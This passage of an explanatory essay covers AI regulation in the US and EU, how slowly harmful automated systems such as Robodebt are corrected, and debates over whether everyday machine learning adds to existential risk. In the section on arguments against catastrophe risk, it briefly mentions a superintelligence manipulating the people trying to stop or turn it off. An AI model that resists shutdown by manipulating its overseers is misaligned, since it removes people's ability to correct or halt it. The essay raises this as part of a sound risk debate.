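Whereas New York City's law only requires employers to measure bias, an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids them to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for race and other protected characteristics. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions. But the law still relies largely on workers to suspect discrimination and complain, and the iTutorGroup case shows how hard that can be.

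### European law on paper and in practice

The European Union's AI Act has much broader requirements. It classifies many everyday uses as high-risk, and companies that supply these systems will have to manage risks, check training data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act specifically mentions automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. Public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders, will also have to assess a system's effects on people's rights before they use it.

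Almost none of this applied to high-risk systems in late 2026. The duties were due to start in August, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Duties for AI inside products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, which is a fair reason for delay. Even so, the main duties will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission's first proposal in April 2021.

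The Digital Services Act has already led to penalties. It requires the largest online platforms to assess each year how their services, including their recommender systems, might contribute to systemic risks such as the spread of illegal goods or damage to elections. The platforms must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. A fine can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*.

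*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists the three fines the Commission had imposed by July 2026. The table adds when each case began, based on *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026), *EU hits Temu with EUR200m DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* (PPC Land, 2026) and *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million, Emphasising E-commerce Platforms' Responsibilities To Consumers* (Mondaq).

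| Company | Case began | Fined | Amount | Main failings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of adverts, limits on researchers' access to data |
| Temu | October 2024 | May 2026 | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | July 2026 | €550 million | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the same risk, including the effect of its recommendations |

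The cases took between 19 and 28 months, and the process continues after a fine. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), Temu had until 28 August to propose a remedy, then a board of national regulators had a month to comment and the Commission had another month to decide. A plan would therefore be approved two years after the investigation began, and Temu might not have changed anything by then. AliExpress may have corrected some faults earlier, since the Commission found that its breach lasted until at least June 2025, more than a year before the fine.

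None of these penalties concerns what ranking does to public opinion. The Commission opened a case about TikTok and the Romanian election in December 2024, but the case hadn't led to a fine by July 2026. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) reported a preliminary finding against TikTok, which the company can contest before the Commission makes a final decision.

The X case shows how much a regulator can learn when it has the power to demand records. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), the Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds checking each application for a verified badge. But the public learned this only because a US House committee released the decision. The Commission refused a request to publish it, arguing partly that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate,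 according to *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026). Secrecy may help the next investigation, but it also prevents researchers and victims from using the evidence.

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, people can generally refuse to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually demand that a human review it.

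Green criticises the word "solely", because an organisation can avoid the rule by having an official approve every score. Courts have narrowed this loophole. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated decision, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. Both rulings came about five years after the law took effect, and both required somebody to sue.

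### Slow learning or a growing backlog

On a hopeful reading, the system is in its early years and starting to work. The European Commission took two years to impose its first fine under the Digital Services Act, then imposed two larger ones within eight months. Courts have made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to evade. New York City's hiring law has been disappointing, but state auditors found out why and made 13 recommendations.

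On the more pessimistic view, institutions are still learning about one generation of systems when organisations start installing the next. General language models came into wide use between the AI Act's first draft and the start of its main duties. The Act's 2024 text exempts many high-risk systems already on the market when those duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must eventually comply. Delaying the duties therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to meet them.

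How quickly people correct a fault seems to depend heavily on who it harms. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, when its own customers' computers were crashing. The Arkansas formula lasted more than two years before a court struck down the rule behind it, and Robodebt lasted over four years from pilot to end. The people those two systems harmed had little power, and the governments saved or collected money while the errors continued. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a sudden failure that hurts powerful organisations will get attention quickly, while slow harm to poorer people may build up.

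Better data could decide between the two readings. For each harmful system, researchers would need the number of people affected and the dates of its introduction, the first complaint, the proof of harm, the order to fix it and the repair. They would also have to include systems that nobody has corrected yet, because leaving them out would make correction look faster than it is. Suppose agencies introduced five faulty systems in 2020, corrected one after a year and another after three, and are still using the other three in late 2026. The average for the corrected systems is two years, but the other three have already lasted more than six.

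Researchers could then compare systems by year of introduction. If those from 2024 are corrected sooner than those from 2016, societies are getting better at correcting them. If correction times stay the same or lengthen while the number of uncorrected systems keeps rising, harmful systems are being introduced faster than they are corrected. Researchers would also need to audit randomly chosen systems, since complaints reveal only the faults that somebody noticed. New York's comparison of 17 missed breaches with one detected is a small example of such a check, and repeating it every year would show whether the agency was improving.

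## General arguments that the risk is overstated

Slow correction matters less if organisations are also slow to adopt new systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI does spread slowly and that this gives societies time to adapt. This is one of several objections that apply to every proposed route to catastrophe.

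### A technology like electricity

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they are comparing it to electricity and the internet, which changed most of economic life but took decades to do it. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity figures. Factories gained much from it only after their owners rearranged them around production lines.

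They expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Their earlier work listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

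Narayanan and Kapoor still expect a good deal of harm, including entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust. They say that if their view of AI is right, these dangers matter far more than a machine takeover. They call the dangers "extremely serious" but "unlikely to be existential", and compare them to the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution.

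The thesis is less reassuring about everyday systems than about advanced ones. Robodebt used averaging and Arkansas used a fixed formula, so the slow spread of complex models would have protected nobody in either case. Inertia can also delay repairs, because an institution that takes ten years to install a system may take as long to remove it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) mentions that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

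They also treat social media as a harder case, because it spread before anyone could agree on what harm it did. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually blame the manufacturer, but researchers still disagree about the effects of social media feeds. They leave out military AI, though they accept that it is a concern. This excludes a mistaken nuclear launch, the only route that looks able to cause a worldwide collapse by itself.

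Finally, the essay describes what its authors consider the median outcome and doesn't attach probabilities to the others. Someone could agree with them about the median and still believe there is a 2% chance of collapse, and most arguments about catastrophe concern unlikely outcomes of this kind.

### How fast AI was spreading in 2026

The pace of AI adoption depends on how it is measured. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, in which 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one part of their business. Most of these firms made limited use of it, with 57% using it in three or fewer business functions.

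Individuals have been quicker to adopt AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI (software that produces content such as text and images) reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use at 62% in May 2026, but only about 16% of people said they used it daily. The 2025 guide similarly distinguishes between having access to a tool and changing one's work because of it.

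These figures broadly support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy. They are much weaker evidence about everyday machine learning as a whole, since credit scores and ranked feeds reached most people in rich countries years ago. The Emirates' plan to move half of government services to AI agents within two years will be a better test of whether institutions are cautious with important decisions. If the plan succeeds on schedule, or fails after being rushed, the claim that high-stakes adoption is always slow will look weaker.

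*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, largely accepts that the labour market will change slowly. It disputes the essay's predictions that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests, and says these predictions have already failed or soon will. If the prediction about persuasion is wrong, the route through public opinion would be more worrying, even if office work had hardly changed.

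The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), also asked whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They say that he accepts their view of the labour market but not their view of the risks, and they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt anything. They propose resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids, but add that governments have invested too little in it and that "we are not great at normal policymaking". This is a large concession, because their thesis depends on institutions adapting.

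### Blaming people instead of software

Other critics say that the real danger is human failings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this as the "Argument from Human Frailty". It holds that AI can threaten humanity only in combination with failings such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation. People can reduce the danger by reducing those failings, which they have good reasons to do anyway. Its proponents conclude that there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligent machines.

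Swoboda and colleagues reply that societies can work on both. They also point out that if every technological accident counts as a human failing, the argument becomes true but useless, because it doesn't help anyone decide which failing to fix.

The argument that people, rather than machines, are to blame is mostly right about everyday systems. Australian officials themselves decided to go ahead with Robodebt. But the software spread their mistake, and the danger is still real even if it depends on human carelessness as well as a computer.

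Another popular argument is that people would have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe, because they could refuse to build a dangerous machine or could turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this because a superintelligence could manipulate the people who tried to stop it. The argument is stronger for everyday systems, since a fraud score can't manipulate anyone. The difficulty with these systems is noticing that it's time to intervene, and then finding somebody with the authority and the motive to do so.

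### Grave harm that stops short of collapse

Wrongly stopping a benefit payment can ruin a family, and distrust can make a government much less effective. Calling either existential seems to stretch the word. If the term covered every serious injustice, it would no longer help identify the dangers that could end civilisation.

Societies have also survived enormous disasters. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in about five years, yet most of its states and towns survived and its population eventually recovered. It's hard to see how biased hiring software or a news feed that promotes angry posts could do more damage.

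Some individual civilisations have not recovered from collapse. After 1492, disease, war and forced labour killed most of the people in the Americas, and the Aztec and Inca states never returned. A run of recoveries also can't rule out a later failure. If each collapse had a one-in-four chance of being permanent, ten in a row would still all end in recovery about 6% of the time. The historical record is fairly good evidence against a high chance of permanent collapse, but not against a chance of one in a hundred.

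The answer also depends partly on what "existential risk" means. Swoboda and colleagues use the term mainly for extinction, because that is the focus of most of the debate about AI. Their definition leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which Ord's includes.

The usual reply to the severity objection is that everyday machine learning needn't cause the catastrophe directly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make this reply, and so does AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decisions. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp describe a chain from human rights violations to the erosion of democracy, then to a failure of coordination, and finally to an inability to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a path to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI.

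This reply avoids the severity objection, but it applies equally to cable television and unfair voting systems, so it needs an estimate of how much machine learning adds to the risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that everyday systems raise the chance of serious democratic decline this century by 5 percentage points. Such a decline raises the chance that governments fail to cooperate against an extreme pandemic by 20 points. The chance of a pandemic that bad is 10%, and one in 20 of those failures leads to permanent collapse. The added risk is then

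0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

If each of the four guesses could be three times too high or too low, the probability could be anywhere between about 1 in 250 and 1 in 1.6 million. The top of that range is higher than Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war this century (about 1 in 1,000). A risk near the bottom would be too small to deserve much attention.

Müller and Spielkamp would probably dislike this calculation, since they accuse writers on existential risk of false precision. But calling one path about as plausible as another already involves comparing two probabilities. A better response to the uncertainty is to measure the steps that researchers can measure. For example, they could compare Australians who received a Robodebt demand with similar people who didn't, to see whether the first group was slower to get vaccinated in 2021. If there was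 no difference, the first step in the chain would look weaker.

### Benefits as well as harms

Machine learning also makes societies safer. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more breast cancers than ordinary screening and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Grey Nearing and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google, reported that their model predicted extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system identified them on the day, including on rivers without gauges. Better diagnosis and earlier warnings add to resilience, which should fall if the accumulative hypothesis is right.

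Nobody appears to have estimated whether everyday machine learning raises or lowers the overall risk of civilisational collapse. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. The estimate covers only generative AI and excludes harm to people who never chose to use it. We can also infer very little from how much people value chatbots about how well their country would handle a pandemic.

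Even a good estimate of the ordinary benefits wouldn't be enough to show that they outweigh the risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that better forecasts and diagnoses save 20,000 lives every year, but that errors in warning systems add a small yearly chance of a war that kills five billion people. If the added chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 5,000 lives a year, a quarter of the number saved. If it is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 50,000 lives a year, which is more than the number saved. We couldn't tell from experience which probability was right, because in either case a century would most likely pass without such a war.

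Societies can accept some of these systems and reject others. Sweden, for example, could keep its breast screening and ban automated debt recovery. The benefits are a reason to keep the systems that produce them, and perhaps to avoid rules so broad that they cover flood forecasts as well as fraud scores, but they are a weak reason to tolerate a faulty system elsewhere.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

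*Big bang, low bar* recounts how the existential risk from AI became a subject for the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. The editors of *Nature* were among the critics who thought the risk was getting too much attention, and they told people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already posed risks. In July 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers similarly argued in the magazine *Noema* that a focus on extinction could keep society from dealing with the harm AI was already doing. They also thought that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its energy and computer chips.

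Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone.

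Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have been less worried about those harms than the control group. The table shows how far their ratings of immediate harms differed from the control group's.

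| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure was clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would appear significant by chance alone. The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is what the distraction hypothesis predicts, and it only just missed significance after the correction, but it didn't recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

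This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to bias, but much weaker evidence about governments and funders. A participant can rate both dangers as very serious, while a regulator has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

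Swoboda and colleagues divided the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They found little evidence for any of them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, for instance, but the success of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings about extinction do. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

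They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction could occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI. The main weakness of their case is that attention to present harms could have grown and still be less than it would have been without the talk of extinction. For example, a governor's veto of a bill isn't evidence of what his legislature would have done with the time it spent on that bill.

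Müller and Spielkamp make the institutional complaint in more detail. They say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the focus on human-level AI. They think work on present harms and work on future harms could in principle help each other. But they see a problem when people multiply a small chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future lives, because no present injustice can outweigh the result. They cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. This evidence is relevant because money is limited in a way that concern is not, but they don't show that the foundation would otherwise have spent the money on the victims of automated decisions.

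The distraction argument is weaker against concerns about everyday machine learning, because the systems that might contribute to a catastrophe are often the ones that harm people now. An independent audit of a model that assesses benefit claims helps claimants, whether or not its purpose is to prevent civilisational collapse. Preventing collapse and reducing present harm can still require different priorities. Someone concerned mainly with collapse would examine missile warning systems and shared security software long before hiring tools, which would delay help for rejected job applicants.

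### What experts have estimated

The best-known probability in this debate is 5%. As Hoes and Gilardi explain, this is machine-learning researchers' median estimate of the chance of an outcome such as extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence. It therefore can't support a claim about systems that never reach that level.

A later survey also asked about particular harms. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and 86% of those who answered the question thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. The share was 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. These answers measure concern, not probability, and a researcher can be extremely concerned about propaganda without expecting it to destroy civilisation.

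Forecasters have also disagreed widely. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was about 12% among AI specialists and 2% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The question covered both a takeover by advanced machines and other disasters, such as a war that began with a faulty warning.

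The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no overall probability of catastrophe. It discusses effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks. It found no clear effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. It also found early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. But it covers general-purpose AI, so it leaves out most of the narrower systems that score claimants or rank posts.

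Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, along with speculative calculations of when a catastrophe might occur. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Some of the review's search terms were phrases such as "rogue AI", so the sample leans towards papers about advanced AI.

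Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI risk has neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model. This is a good reason to distrust a single number, but a less persuasive reason not to estimate the risk at all, because a government deciding how much to spend on checking its warning systems has to judge the risk, even if only implicitly.

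No published estimate seems to isolate the risk from everyday machine learning from that of advanced AI, but researchers could survey experts to get one. Each expert would estimate the chance of worldwide collapse this century twice: once for the world as it is, and once for a world in which clerks, editors and officers still did all the scoring, ranking and forecasting themselves. Both estimates would exclude takeovers by human-level machines. The difference would still be a guess, but it would show whether experts disagree about how much harm everyday systems add or about whether they add any.
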